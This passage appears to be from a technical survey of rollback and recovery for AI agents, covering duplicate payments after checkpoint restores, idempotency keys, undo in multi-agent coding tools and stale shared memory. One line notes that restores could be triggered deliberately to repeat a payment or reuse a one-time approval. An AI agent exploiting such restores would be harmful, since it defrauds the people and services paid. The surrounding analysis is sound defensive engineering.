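Each transfer looks normal in the ledger because it has its own reference. But the ledger now contains a payment that is missing from the agent's restored history. Anyone who reads the ledger acts on both payments. A bookkeeping program reports costs of $1,000, and Bob may deliver twice the goods. The ledger is a hidden channel, and its readers are orphans that the framework has no record of. The agent can also be affected if it checks the account balance and finds $500 less than it expects. Correcting all these readers would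 require repair messages like Aire's, and every service involved would have to accept them.

### Idempotency keys

Payment services are already designed to handle repeated requests, because a client often can't tell whether the network lost its request or only the reply. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the client attaches to a request and reuses if it repeats the request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes how the payment company Stripe handles these keys. If a key arrives again with the same request details, Stripe returns the original result without charging again, but it rejects the request if the details differ.

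Li proves that a client's request takes effect exactly once if the client repeats it with the same key until it receives a reply, provided the service carries out at most one request per key. Every copy of the request has the same key, so only one copy can take effect, and the client keeps trying until one does.

An ordinary program can save its key or compute it the same way each time. Zheng's agent kept its key only in the work the rollback erased, so the restored model wrote a new one. Always choosing the model's most likely output would not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the processors can still change the text. A reference taken from the task, such as an invoice number, would be easier to reproduce than a random one.

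Zheng and colleagues tested this case with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B. They placed the checkpoint just before the transfer and used a simulated bank that checked for repeated references. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but with only ten trials, the true rate of duplicates after a restore could be as low as about 70%. The test also doesn't measure how often agents crash at that moment in practice, and a real bank might have other checks.

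The researchers also found at least 45 reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n. Some of these problems, such as tools running twice after the user approved them, may not involve a rollback. Someone could also trigger restores deliberately to repeat a payment or reuse a one-time approval, so services need their own record of the approvals they have already accepted.

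### Paying first or saving first

Developers could try to fix this by changing when the agent saves its progress. Wu and colleagues tested two orders in 96 workflows. The agent either acted and then saved a record that it had acted, or saved the record first. They caused a failure between the two steps and resumed from the latest checkpoint. They counted a recovery as failed if the agent repeated an effect or skipped one that had never happened.

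| Action | Workflows | Failed when acting first | Failed when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| All | 96 | 90 | 93 |

These rates apply only to failures between the two steps. That interval may be very short, but it can be longer than a developer expects. In a LangGraph workflow that Wu and colleagues built, one node made a payment and then fetched the receipt, and LangGraph saved a checkpoint only after the whole node finished. If the receipt service failed, the latest checkpoint still listed the payment as pending even though the bank had already paid. Fetching the receipt in a separate node would shorten the interval but not eliminate it.

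The gap remains because the bank and the agent keep separate records, and no single step changes both.

| Order | When the agent crashes | Checkpoint | Ledger | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then save | before paying | not paid | not paid | pay |
| Pay, then save | after paying | not paid | paid | continue |
| Save, then pay | before paying | paid | not paid | pay |
| Save, then pay | after paying | paid | paid | continue |

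Whichever order the agent uses, it finds the same checkpoint after both crashes but should act differently after each, so no rule based on the checkpoint alone can be right both times.

The ledger has the missing information, so the agent could check it before paying. In Li's tests, leading models told to act exactly once made duplicates in only 0.5% of episodes where such a check could reveal the result. But those agents had seen an error message. A restored agent has no reason to check unless the framework tells it about the rollback.

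Checking also fails if the payment is still on its way. Suppose an agent that finds no payment always pays again within time *T*, and a completed payment takes time *λ* to appear in the ledger. If the original payment goes through after a delay *δ*, where

*δ* > *T* + *λ*

then everything the agent sees before it pays again is the same as if the original payment had failed. It therefore pays twice. Waiting solves this if the bank guarantees a maximum delay, but few services publish one. When a request was still on its way, the same leading models made duplicates in 56% of episodes.

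An agent can at least detect that it doesn't know whether a payment went through if it makes one record before paying and another of the result. If it finds only the first record after a crash, it can stop and ask. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on several kinds of machine, tests this by stopping an agent just after an outside service has completed the third of six stages. With a journal, the system paused instead of repeating the stage, but the journal could not show whether the stage had taken effect. Avoiding duplicates depended on the service recognising repeated keys. All 24 runs eventually produced the correct output, but together they left 174 effects in the service's database when only 144 were needed.

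*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar crash test for the most dangerous step in a workflow. The recovered agent should return the earlier result, bring the outside service to the same state, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown.

### What to save before a payment

*Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) gives a rule, more general than output commit, for what a program must save. In the paper's example, a program flips a coin and prints the result. It prints "heads", crashes, returns to an earlier state, flips again and prints "tails". The user has now seen both results, which could not happen in a run without a failure.

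The coin flip is a *non-deterministic event*, meaning that it may turn out differently the second time. Printing is a *visible event*, because it affects the user. Suppose event number *i* of process *p* is non-deterministic and may have influenced event *e*, which is either visible or a save. The *Save-work theorem* guarantees consistent recovery from a simple crash if and only if, in every such case,

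*p* saves its state at some event *j* ≥ *i*, either before *e* or in one indivisible step with it

For the paying agent, the model's output corresponds to the coin flip, and the transfer is the visible event. The agent broke the rule by using a random reference before the framework had saved it. If the framework had saved the complete request, the restored agent could have resent it with the same reference. Logging the model's output would also be enough, as logging P's clock reading was in the price file example. Saving the request first differs from the saving-first order that Wu and colleagues tested, because the saved record contains what the agent is about to send and does not list the payment as done.

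The rule still allows duplicates. Lowell and colleagues accept a recovery that repeats earlier output, because preventing every repeat is very hard and users can probably overlook it. But a customer will not overlook a second charge. An idempotency key makes a repeated payment request harmless as long as it is identical to the first. The program can ensure this by resending the saved request, and the bank then returns the original result.

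Saving the request doesn't help if the request was the mistake. An agent that has saved an order to pay the wrong person will repeat it after every restore. Lowell and colleagues found a similar conflict in ordinary programs, where saving enough state to hide a crash can also preserve the error that caused it. This conflict made fully automatic recovery impossible for more than 90% of application faults and 3–15% of operating system faults.

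### What each remedy demands of the service

The remedies differ in how much help they need from the bank or other service.

| Remedy | What the service must do | What the agent's operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Keys from outside the model | Recognise repeated keys | Durable storage for the keys, and a way to tell when a request is a repeat |
| A log of effects | Reply as usual | A log that survives the rollback, and a way to compare requests |
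| Staged effects | Nothing while the effect waits, but recognise repeated keys if a crash interrupts the release | A description of each tool, and a task that can wait for the result |
| Compensation | Offer an operation that offsets the original, such as a refund | A record of what to offset |

### Keys from outside the model

Li tested nine models with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Only a few operations originally accepted keys. When every write accepted one, agents used keys in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the episodes that still had duplicates, the agent had either made its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. When software outside the model attached the keys, every required effect happened exactly once in 99% of episodes.

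These agents could copy an old key because they kept their conversations, but a restored agent may have nothing to copy. Even without a rollback, a model can fail to reuse its keys. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that rewrote a block of code after it failed partway through. In a pilot with 17 episodes and one small model, the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote the code. Harmful actions followed in five to seven episodes when the system enforced keys, compared with six when it used none. They also report that agents in an earlier study, Rubicon, wrote new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. The pilot is too small to contradict Li's results, but it gives another reason not to leave keys to the model.

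Software could instead compute the key from the contents of the request, such as the recipient and amount. If Bob then sent two separate invoices for $500, the bank would pay only one. Wang and colleagues also point out that a model may write the same request differently the second time. That could change the key, and the bank would then pay the same invoice twice.

Trofimov and Novikov checked content matching against recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. They estimate that about one in four recoveries from partly completed code left a harmful result, usually a duplicate. Content matching would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries in their sample, depending on how strictly it compared requests. But it would also have matched necessary actions in 30 episodes, such as adding a product to the cart again after clearing it. It could not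 catch a wrong order that the agent had never placed before.

Using a key from the task, such as an invoice number, avoids much of this guessing because two invoices have different numbers. The software must also store the key where the rollback won't change it, as with the rollback count in the factory database.

### A log that replays or forks

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a layer between the agent and its tools that needs no special support from the bank. It would log every irreversible call and its response. After a restore, another language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change, such as references and times, and check those that matter, such as the amount and recipient.

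If the new call has the same purpose, ACRFence returns the old response without contacting the bank, so Bob would keep only $500. If the recipient or amount has changed, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the agent the log. The agent must then explicitly *fork*, or start a new branch of work, before it can make the different payment. Replaying the log every time would be too strict because a restored agent may have a good reason to try something else.

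Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence in their paper, so its accuracy and overhead are unknown. The model that compares requests might mistake the payment of a second, genuine $500 invoice for a repeat of the first. Also, if the layer crashed after the bank paid but before logging the bank's response, the log would lack that response, just as a checkpoint would.

### Holding the payment back

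According to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), a system that cannot restore the state from before a payment can either hold the payment back or compensate for it afterwards. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that combines the two. The system lets reversible actions such as hotel reservations happen immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds emails and bank transfers, tells the agent that they are queued, and releases them once the related steps have finished and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive.

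In one test, workflows failed in five different ways, 100 times each, before they should have sent an email. The system that restored a checkpoint and repeated the work sent 200 of the 500 unwanted emails. Compensation alone let 400 through, because nobody can unsend an email. Atomix sent none. In a separate test where the emails should have been sent, every system sent all 500. Two alternatives matched Atomix's result but needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. When the researchers deliberately labelled the emails as reversible, Atomix let 300 through, so the protection depends on correct labels.

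Staging can't help when the next step needs the result of the payment. Zheng's agent, for example, could not have obtained a genuine receipt for a transfer still in a queue. Also, if a task has to release two irreversible effects, one may succeed and the other fail. Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that Atomix prevents every duplicate after a crash.

A system can crash after it sends a payment but before it records the bank's reply. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) handles this by putting external effects in an *outbox*, where each entry has an idempotency key and a status. After a crash, unsent entries stay in the outbox. The system resends an entry only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. If the outcome remains unclear, it keeps a record for review or compensation.

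Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its tests before they could do harm, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. These workflows tested dangerous combinations of steps, such as reading a secret and then sending a message based on it, rather than repeated payments. In the recovery tests, Cordon undid mistakes in five scripted sequences, and the agent's work resumed correctly in all 15 trials. These tests are good evidence that Cordon restores local files, but much weaker evidence that it can recover from a payment interrupted partway through.

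### Reversing what has already happened

*Planarian* relies on compensation and sends each change to a remote service through a *proxy*, an intermediary program. For a database, the proxy saves the old rows, makes the change and lists the affected rows, all in one transaction. To roll back, it works backward from the latest change, restoring the old rows and deleting the new ones. It rejects any request it cannot reverse. In tests with 50 database tasks, saving after every request and then rolling back added 3% to the total time.

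The prototype supports only SQL databases, so it could not reverse the transfer to Bob. For other services, someone has to specify which operation offsets which. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes listing each tool's offsetting operation in its description and having a fixed program run it, because a model planning its own recovery may offset something unnecessarily or miss an effect. The bank would still have to offer refunds, and the customer would have paid twice until the refund arrived, so Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

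Planarian also assumes that no other user of the service affects the data the agent reads or changes. Otherwise, a rollback could erase another agent's update or turn an agent that had read the row into an orphan, as in the price file example.

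## Several coding agents in one repository

Planarian assumes that agents do not share data. This rarely holds for a team of coding agents, because they all work in one *repository*, which contains a software project's files and their earlier versions. The agents also use some of these files to divide up the work and report what they have finished. Undoing one agent's edit can therefore affect agents that never exchanged a message with that agent.

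### Claiming a task with a text file

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a large project of this kind from early 2026. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel. Using the model cost just under $20,000.

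No program assigned the tasks, and the agents had no way to send one another messages. Each agent worked in its own container with its own copy of the repository, and they exchanged changes through a central copy:

1. To claim a task, an agent added a text file such as parse_if_statement.txt to a directory called current_tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second one choose another.
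2. When the agent had finished, it fetched the other agents' changes, merged them with its own and sent the result to the central copy. It then removed its claim.
3. A new session started in a fresh container, with no memory of the previous one. It learned the state of the project from progress files that the agents kept up to date.

A protocol that recorded only messages would have found no dependencies among the 16 agents, since they influenced one another only through files. An agent's claim on a task is also a hidden channel. If somebody restored the central copy to the previous day's version because a new feature had broken the compiler, any claims that existed the day before would reappear, and the agents would avoid those tasks even though nobody was working on them.

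The agents still interfered with one another despite having private copies. Merge conflicts were frequent, though the agents could usually resolve them. When they began to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler, GCC, compile most of the kernel's files, so that each agent found different bugs in the rest.

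New features often broke existing ones, which was a good reason to undo some changes. But Carlini does not describe undoing one agent's work while the others continued. The project is good evidence of how agents come to depend on one another through files, but not of how much work a rollback would take or discard.

### Undo in Cursor and Claude Code

Cursor is a code editor that can run several agents at once. In the forum thread *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user running an October 2025 version reported that undoing one agent's changes also undid those of every other active agent. In the steps for reproducing the problem, two agents edit different documents. A Cursor employee replied that it looked like a critical regression (a fault introduced by an update) and suggested installing a newer version.

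The problem came up again in a later thread, *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask*. Staff explained that local agents share one working directory and that each conversation saves its own copies of files. Undoing a conversation's changes restores those copies, which overwrites anything other agents have since written to the same files. Staff called this a known limitation and gave no date for a fix.

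Suppose one agent edits line 10 of a file and another later edits line 200. Restoring the first agent's copy from before its edit removes both edits, while the second agent's conversation still lists its edit as done. This explains losses in files that both agents had changed, but not the first complaint, which involved separate files.

Cursor's documentation, as reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), says that a checkpoint is a snapshot of all modified files and that a restore returns all files to that state. This wording does not distinguish one agent's changes from another's. An older Cursor page says that checkpoints track only the agent's changes, not manual edits. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, Cursor staff confirmed that a restore does not fully undo changes by *subagents*, the helpers that an agent starts for part of its task.

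According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both.

| Change | Does restoring the files undo it? |
|---|---|
| Edit by Claude's file-editing tools | Yes |
| Change by a shell command | No, unless an editing tool also changed that file |
| Edit by a subagent | Usually not |
| Manual edit, or edit by another session | Normally not, unless this session changed the same file |
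| Edit to a file that is a symbolic or hard link | No |

The exceptions in the second and fourth rows can lose people's work, because restoring an old copy of a file removes everyone's later edits to it. Anthropic's *file checkpointing*, which covers agents that developers build with the same software, adds that restoring the files leaves the conversation unchanged. This allows the mismatch described earlier between a file and its test results.

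These checkpoints record what agents wrote, but not what they read.

### Undoing one change to config.py

Suppose agents A, B and C share a working directory. In it, config.py sets a timeout, which is how long the project's programs wait for a server to respond.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Changes the timeout in config.py from 30 seconds to 30,000 milliseconds |
| 2 | A | Sends C a message asking it to correct a spelling mistake in README.md |
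| 3 | B | Reads config.py and writes client.py, which divides the timeout by 1,000 to get seconds |
| 4 | C | Corrects README.md |
| 5 | B | Tests client.py and writes "client works" in PROGRESS.md |
| 6 | C | Reads PROGRESS.md and deploys the project to a live server |

The user then finds that an older program, report.py, still treats the timeout as seconds. If a server fails to respond, that program now waits more than eight hours. The user decides to undo A's change, and the result depends on what else is rolled back with it.

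| What goes back | What the user loses | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A's files only | A's edit | client.py waits only 0.03 seconds, PROGRESS.md still says it works, and the live server still has A's change |
| The whole workspace | A's edit, client.py, the spelling correction, the progress note and any edits by the user | B and C remember work that no longer exists, and the live server still has A's change |
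| A, and everyone A messaged | A's edit, the spelling correction and C's memory of deploying | The same faults as in the first row, and C may deploy again |
| A, and everyone who read affected files | A's edit, client.py, the progress note and C's memory of deploying | The live server still has A's change |

If the three agents were separate Claude Code sessions, restoring A's files would follow the first policy. The timeout would return to 30, and client.py would divide it by 1,000, leaving 0.03 seconds. Most servers can't respond that quickly, so nearly every request would fail. The live server would still have the matching pair of files, so client.py would continue to work there, but report.py would remain faulty until the next deployment, which would fix it and break client.py.

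Restoring the whole workspace makes the files consistent again. Unity, the game software company, describes this kind of restore for its AI assistant, which reverts all changes made after the checkpoint. In the example, this erases C's spelling correction, which was unrelated to the timeout. B's conversation still lists client.py as finished, unless the system restores conversations too. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a checkpoint that covers files, the conversation and connected databases, but restoring it does not revert the deployed version.

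Following messages to decide which agents to roll back, as the standard protocols do, gives the worst result here. C is rolled back because A sent it a message about spelling, but B, which used the new timeout, is not. C also forgets that it deployed the project, so it may read "client works" in PROGRESS.md and deploy again, this time with the broken combination of files. If A had sent no messages, this policy would give the same result as undoing A's files alone.

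Only the fourth policy finds the right agents. A changed config.py, B read it and wrote client.py and PROGRESS.md, and C read PROGRESS.md before deploying. C can keep its spelling correction if the system has a checkpoint taken between steps 4 and 6. Strictly, the correction is an orphan because A's request for it is gone, but keeping it does no harm.

This policy still discards all of client.py, although only one line is wrong. Retro would instead rerun B's work with the old timeout. Either approach must also compensate for the change to the live server by deploying a corrected version.

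### Why coding agents are especially exposed

The fourth policy needs a complete record of reads and writes, which a log of tool calls does not provide. A call to a file-editing tool names the file it changes, but a shell command that reformats the whole project can change hundreds of files without naming any of them.

In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) examined 52 real sessions with coding agents and counted 11,070 shell commands and 3,836 file edits. About 39% of the shell commands combined several operations or contained a short program, which makes their effects harder to predict from the text. These figures don't measure how many files the agents changed through the shell, and many of the commands probably only searched for something or ran tests.

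An operating system can record which files a command opens, as Speculator did. But an agent often searches the entire repository, which would create many false dependencies. Suppose B searches 400 files for the word "timeout" and finds it in three. The search program opens all 400, so undoing a change to any of them would roll B back. This conclusion is based on how search programs work, not on measurements.

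The other 397 files did have a slight influence, because a match in any of them would have changed the result. As in Retro, the system could repeat the search after an undo and leave B alone if the output was the same. This would work well because searches are fast and give the same result on the same files.

Anything an agent has read also stays in its conversation and can influence everything it writes afterwards. Restoring config.py does not remove the number 30,000 from B's conversation. *AgentRewind* measured the effect of such leftover text on single agents, using 82 engineering tasks and GPT-5.4.

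| What the rollback restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and conversation | 87.8% |
| Files only | 65.9% |
| Conversation only | 43.9% |
| No rollback available | 62.2% |

Leaving the abandoned work in the conversation removed most of the benefit of rollback, and leaving it in the files made the results worse than having no rollback. It is reasonable to infer that A's erased setting would mislead B in the same way, but the test did not involve other agents.

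Rerunning an agent's work may not reproduce it either. The same researchers ran 656 combinations of task, model and recovery strategy three times each, with the model set to choose its most likely output. In 25.3% of the combinations, some runs succeeded and others failed. Differences in tools and timing contributed, so the figure does not measure the model's variation alone. But it also leaves out differences between successful runs, which can produce different code. If Retro reran B, the new client.py would probably differ from the old one even where the timeout had no influence, so the repair could spread needlessly.

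People edit the files too, often without telling the agents. Kiro, another coding tool, warns that restoring a checkpoint erases any edits a user made to a file after the tool saved its copy. Such warnings confirm that the problem exists, but not how often users lose work.

### Reverting a commit

Cursor's staff advise users to save their work in Git more often, especially before starting parallel tasks. Users can then undo a saved set of changes, called a *commit*, with `git revert`, which adds a new commit with the opposite changes. Unlike restoring a copy of the whole file, this keeps other agents' edits elsewhere in the file. If the same lines have since changed, Git reports a conflict for the user to resolve.

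Committing also protects against other faults. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Razumovskiy reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. Cursor's staff said the cause appeared to be a bug in a workspace operation, separate from checkpoints, and that Git had probably kept a recoverable copy.

In the example, nobody else has changed the line with the timeout, so git revert succeeds without a conflict. The result is the same as undoing A's files alone, because Git compares only text and does not check whether client.py still works with config.py. Using git revert also requires A's edits to be in their own commit, but in a shared working directory, an agent that commits all current changes can include other agents' edits.

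Git's history contains some information about dependencies, because each commit identifies the version it builds on. If B had A's change when it committed client.py, the history links B's commit back to A's. But it also links every later commit by an agent that had fetched A's change, including C's spelling correction. The history therefore shows only what an agent could have read.

### A working copy for each agent

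An agent can avoid affecting others by working on its own copy until its changes are ready. Git supports this with *worktrees*. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes a worktree as a separate working directory with its own files and branch. A *branch* is a line of versions that a user can later merge with others.

If A worked this way, its new timeout would stay in A's worktree until somebody merged it. A user who found the mistake before then could delete the worktree without affecting B or C. As with CprFS, the delay is a drawback if B needs the new setting, because B has to wait for the merge. Once B has used the setting, undoing the change causes the same problem as before.

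Worktrees also share the repository's history, which an agent can damage. In one *AgentRewind* task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and recover colleagues' work that no longer belongs to any branch. Removing the passwords completely involves deleting old commits that no branch contains, so an agent that does this first also destroys the colleagues' work. In a repository with several worktrees, one agent's clean-up could likewise delete old commits that another still needed to recover.

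Some shared state is outside Git. The setup examples in Cursor's *Worktrees* copy a .env file, which typically contains passwords and service addresses, from the main directory into each new worktree. One example then runs database migrations, which change the database's structure. If the copied file points every worktree to the same database, a migration by A can break B's tests, and deleting A's worktree will not reverse the migration.

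Starting a new task can remove an older task's files. By default, Cursor keeps at most 25 worktrees on a machine and removes older ones when a new worktree would exceed that limit. This includes worktrees that the user created directly with Git.

### Checking the combined files

Aegis OS also gives each agent a private copy but adds a check before the agent's changes reach the shared files. Zhao designed it mainly to reduce how often agents must ask for permission. An agent can work in its own copy without asking, and the user only has to approve the commit. The copies share unchanged data on disk, so creating one for a project with 1,000 files took 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac, compared with 125 milliseconds for a Git worktree.

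When an agent commits, Aegis OS compares three versions of each changed file: the one the agent started from, the current shared version and the agent's own. If two agents changed different lines, it combines their edits. If they changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it rejects the entire commit and reports where the conflict is. Before it writes anything to the shared directory, it can run a compiler or tests on the combined files.

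In one test, an agent renamed a function from calc_fee to calc_service_fee at the top of a file. Another agent, still using the old version, added a call to calc_fee near the bottom. The edits were on different lines, so the text could be combined, but the resulting program would not compile. Zhao compared Aegis OS with agents that wrote directly to a shared directory.

| Test | Shared directory | Aegis OS |
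|---|---|---|
| Three agents edit different parts of one file | Kept one agent's work | Kept all three agents' work |
| Two agents change the same line | Detected 0 of 10 conflicts | Detected 10 of 10 |
| One agent renames a function, another calls the old name | Detected 0 of 10 conflicts | Detected 10 of 10 |

All ten trials with the renamed function used the same conflict, which the compiler was certain to detect. They show that the mechanism works, but not what proportion of real conflicts it would catch. The shared directory is also a weak comparison because it had no checks. Running the same compiler there after every edit would have revealed the broken program, though only after the broken code had reached the other agents.

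A compiler would not catch the mismatch between config.py and client.py, because 30 and 30,000 are both valid numbers, but a test that connected client.py to a slow server would. If the user submitted the undo as its own commit, Aegis OS could run this test on the combined files and reject the undo before it changed anything. The user would then know to correct client.py in the same commit. This is an improvement on git revert, which would leave the client broken without reporting a problem. But it depends on somebody having written the right test, and the test would not reveal that C had already deployed the project.

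Agents in Aegis OS can also return their private copies to earlier snapshots, but the rollback leaves some state unchanged. The system keeps compiled Rust code outside the copy to speed up the next compilation. Snapshots preserve the source files' modification times, so a build tool that relies on these times might treat the restored files as already compiled and reuse code from the erased version. The messages agents send each other and the files they publish to a shared store are also outside the private copy.

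### The repository's history and the team's task board

The file snapshots in *AgentRewind* exclude .git, the directory where Git keeps a repository's history. The system copies the history separately for repositories in subdirectories of the workspace and can restore it. It doesn't do this when the workspace itself is the repository, so commits an agent made before a rollback stay in the history.

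Suppose A changes the timeout, commits the change and then rolls back. config.py contains 30 again, but the latest commit still contains 30,000, so Git shows the restored value as an uncommitted edit. If B starts a worktree from that commit, it gets 30,000, the value A rolled back.

Only two of the 82 test tasks had a repository at the top level. Four had one in a subdirectory, and 76 had none. Software projects usually keep their repository at the top level, so the problem is probably much more common in practice. Restoring the .git directory would not be safe with several agents, because it would also erase commits the others had made since the checkpoint.

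A team's plan can fall outside the recovery boundary too. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a system in which one agent coordinates several others through a task board. Each item has a description, a status and the agents responsible for it, and can also list its dependencies and the results agents have returned. Depending on the setup, the agents work in private worktrees or share one workspace and avoid each other's files by convention.

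The links between items could help identify what to undo. If the coordinator had recorded that client.py depended on the new timeout and that the deployment depended on client.py, following the links from A's task would identify both and leave the spelling correction alone. This would avoid the false dependencies that come from recording every file an agent opens. But the coordinator has to enter the links, so if B had read config.py on its own initiative, the dependency would be missing from the board. Birman had the same objection to tickets that programmers must remember to pass along.

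The board is held in the memory of the program that runs the team, and the system does not save it together with the files. After a crash, the user's software may still have the last version of the board it received, but the system can't restore the files to match it, so a resumed team has to work with the current files.

If the user restored the files from a backup made before step 1, a surviving copy of the board could still mark B's client as finished. The coordinator might then assign C to deploy a client that no longer exists. *Apodex 1.1* identifies the natural next step as saving matching versions of the board, the conversation and the files.

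## Wrong records in documents and memory that agents share

Code usually names the files and functions it depends on, so a search can find at least some of what an undo will affect. The effects are harder to trace in ordinary documents, because an agent may read a figure, draw a conclusion from it and write that conclusion elsewhere in different words. Restoring the figure leaves the conclusion in place, and a search for the old figure won't find it.

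### From a delivery time to a Christmas deadline

Suppose an online shop keeps its delivery time in a shared document. The correct figure is 12 days, but an employee changes it to 2 by mistake. The shop's agents also share a *memory store*, a database of notes that they can search in later tasks.

| Step | Shared document | Memory store | Public help page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee enters the wrong figure | 2 days | | |
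| 2. Agent A summarises the document | 2 days | "Orders arrive within a week" | |
| 3. Agent B reads the note and updates the help page | 2 days | "Orders arrive within a week" | "Order by 20 December for Christmas" |
| 4. The employee restores the document | 12 days | "Orders arrive within a week" | "Order by 20 December for Christmas" |

A customer who orders on 20 December will now receive the parcel on 1 January. The note and the deadline are both orphans, but neither contains the old delivery time, and B never opened the document. A log of file accesses would show that A read the document before writing the note. But if A had also read 50 others, the log wouldn't show which document the sentence came from.

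Databases can update some copies automatically, but only along links that a designer set up in advance. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) gives the example of a project deadline. Zep, a memory system that stores facts as links in a graph, can mark the old deadline as invalid, but it does not then recheck the meetings and team assignments that depended on that deadline.

### Copies that outlast the correction

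In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave agents a memory store that held an outdated company policy and its replacement. In one case, the old policy let an agent approve new software after a single review, and the new one did not. Some memory systems keep outdated records and mark them as revoked. Two systems returned these records to agents, one only after the researchers changed a setting. The agents then took the forbidden action in 43% of 1,620 trials. Withholding the marked records reduced this to zero.

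In a second experiment, the first agent acted on the old policy and its decision went into the store as a new record. The researchers withheld the old policy only after that, as if somebody had corrected the original too late. Agents working on later, related tasks still took the forbidden action in 72–83% of cases. The filter did not remove the saved decision because it was a current record.

Those figures come from tests in which the researchers wrote the decision directly into the store. When the memory system saved notes by its normal method, it kept only 43 of 358 decisions, and the rate was 7.5–12.8%. How far an error spreads therefore depends heavily on what agents save. This experiment used only one memory system, Graphiti.

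A second agent is a poor check on the first if both read the same store. In another test, one agent acted and a second was asked separately what the policy required. When the first agent chose the forbidden action and saved its decision, the second agreed in 96% of cases. When the first saved nothing, the second still agreed in 82% of cases, because both had found the same outdated policy.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six memory systems after a source was deleted or corrected, or a tool was changed. Between 70% and 94% of the affected summaries, stored results and other items remained available to agents. The researchers' own system, MemoRepair, withdraws everything that depends on the changed source, then rebuilds what it can. It left no affected item available, but the design guarantees this if the record of dependencies is complete, which the researchers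 assumed. After corrections, it successfully rebuilt 45% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 33% on the other.

Such systems need recorded links because similar wording doesn't reliably show which notes depend on a wrong document. A system that searched for notes resembling the delivery document could overlook the Christmas deadline and withdraw a correct note about delivery charges. *PACMI* (2026) describes a system that follows links for this reason and leaves a note alone if its only connection is a similar subject.

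### Rollback in 27 of 435 works

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on information from earlier sessions. Of the 435 works it covers, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 27 offer any form of rollback, which the survey defines to include three quite different operations.

| Kind of rollback | What it reverses | Example from the shop |
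|---|---|---|
| Internal state | A stored fact or summary | Removing A's note |
| Workflow | The completed steps of an unfinished task | Cancelling the advertisements for a half-prepared Christmas campaign |
| External effect | Something that has already happened outside | Refunding a customer who ordered too late |

The survey does not count the three separately, but Ding and colleagues expect the last to be the rarest.

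They started with 97 works from earlier surveys and closely related research, followed citations, and added more works over 15 rounds of searching. All but some older foundational works date from January 2023 to June 2026. Many of the searches were specifically for rollback, deletion and permissions. They labelled each work by its type, its subject, the stages of handling information it covered and the properties it addressed, such as where a record came from.

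A second coder independently labelled 236 of the works. They agreed on 82% of the labels for stages, but on only 11 of the 19 works that either coder had labelled as rollback, so the figure of 27 is a rough estimate. The share, about 6%, is also hard to interpret. Searching for rollback would have raised it, but the 435 works include surveys, benchmarks and psychology papers about human memory, most of which could not have offered rollback. Still, the gap between 27 and 269 is too large for labelling errors to explain.

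Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it took. That claim seems too strong, since they cite Cordon, whose small recovery tests are described earlier. They also cite *MEME* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether a system revises facts that depend on one that has been updated. Current systems scored 3% on this, and 1% on recognising that an earlier answer had become uncertain.

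The survey's main argument is that rollback is impossible, even in principle, unless the system notes, at the time an agent acts, which records justified the action. In the shop, B would link the help page to A's note, and A would link the note to the document, much as Cheriton and Skeen's trading floors linked each computed price to the one it came from. Without these links, nobody could tell from the deadline itself where it came from. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that repairs memory by following such links, but it likewise never repairs a conclusion whose origin nobody recorded.

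The argument holds for selective rollback but not for every kind of rollback. The SCR algorithm described earlier restored all files and processes to their state at a single moment, without recording which processes had read which files. But a shop cannot return its documents, staff and customers to an earlier state, so selective repair is usually its only option.

### Marking a searchable copy as out of date

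Agents that work with PDFs and spreadsheets often search a *parsed* copy, which is text that a program has extracted from the original file. After an edit, the parsed copy contains the old figures until the program runs again. An agent can therefore read one version and submit another. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *StagedWorkspace*, describe a workspace that detects this. At time *t* it gives the agent three things:

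- *W*ₜ, the current files
- *C*ₜ, the parsed copies, each with the location and *hash* (a fingerprint of the contents) of the file it came from
- Δₜ = δ(*W*₀, *W*ₜ), the differences between the starting files and the current ones

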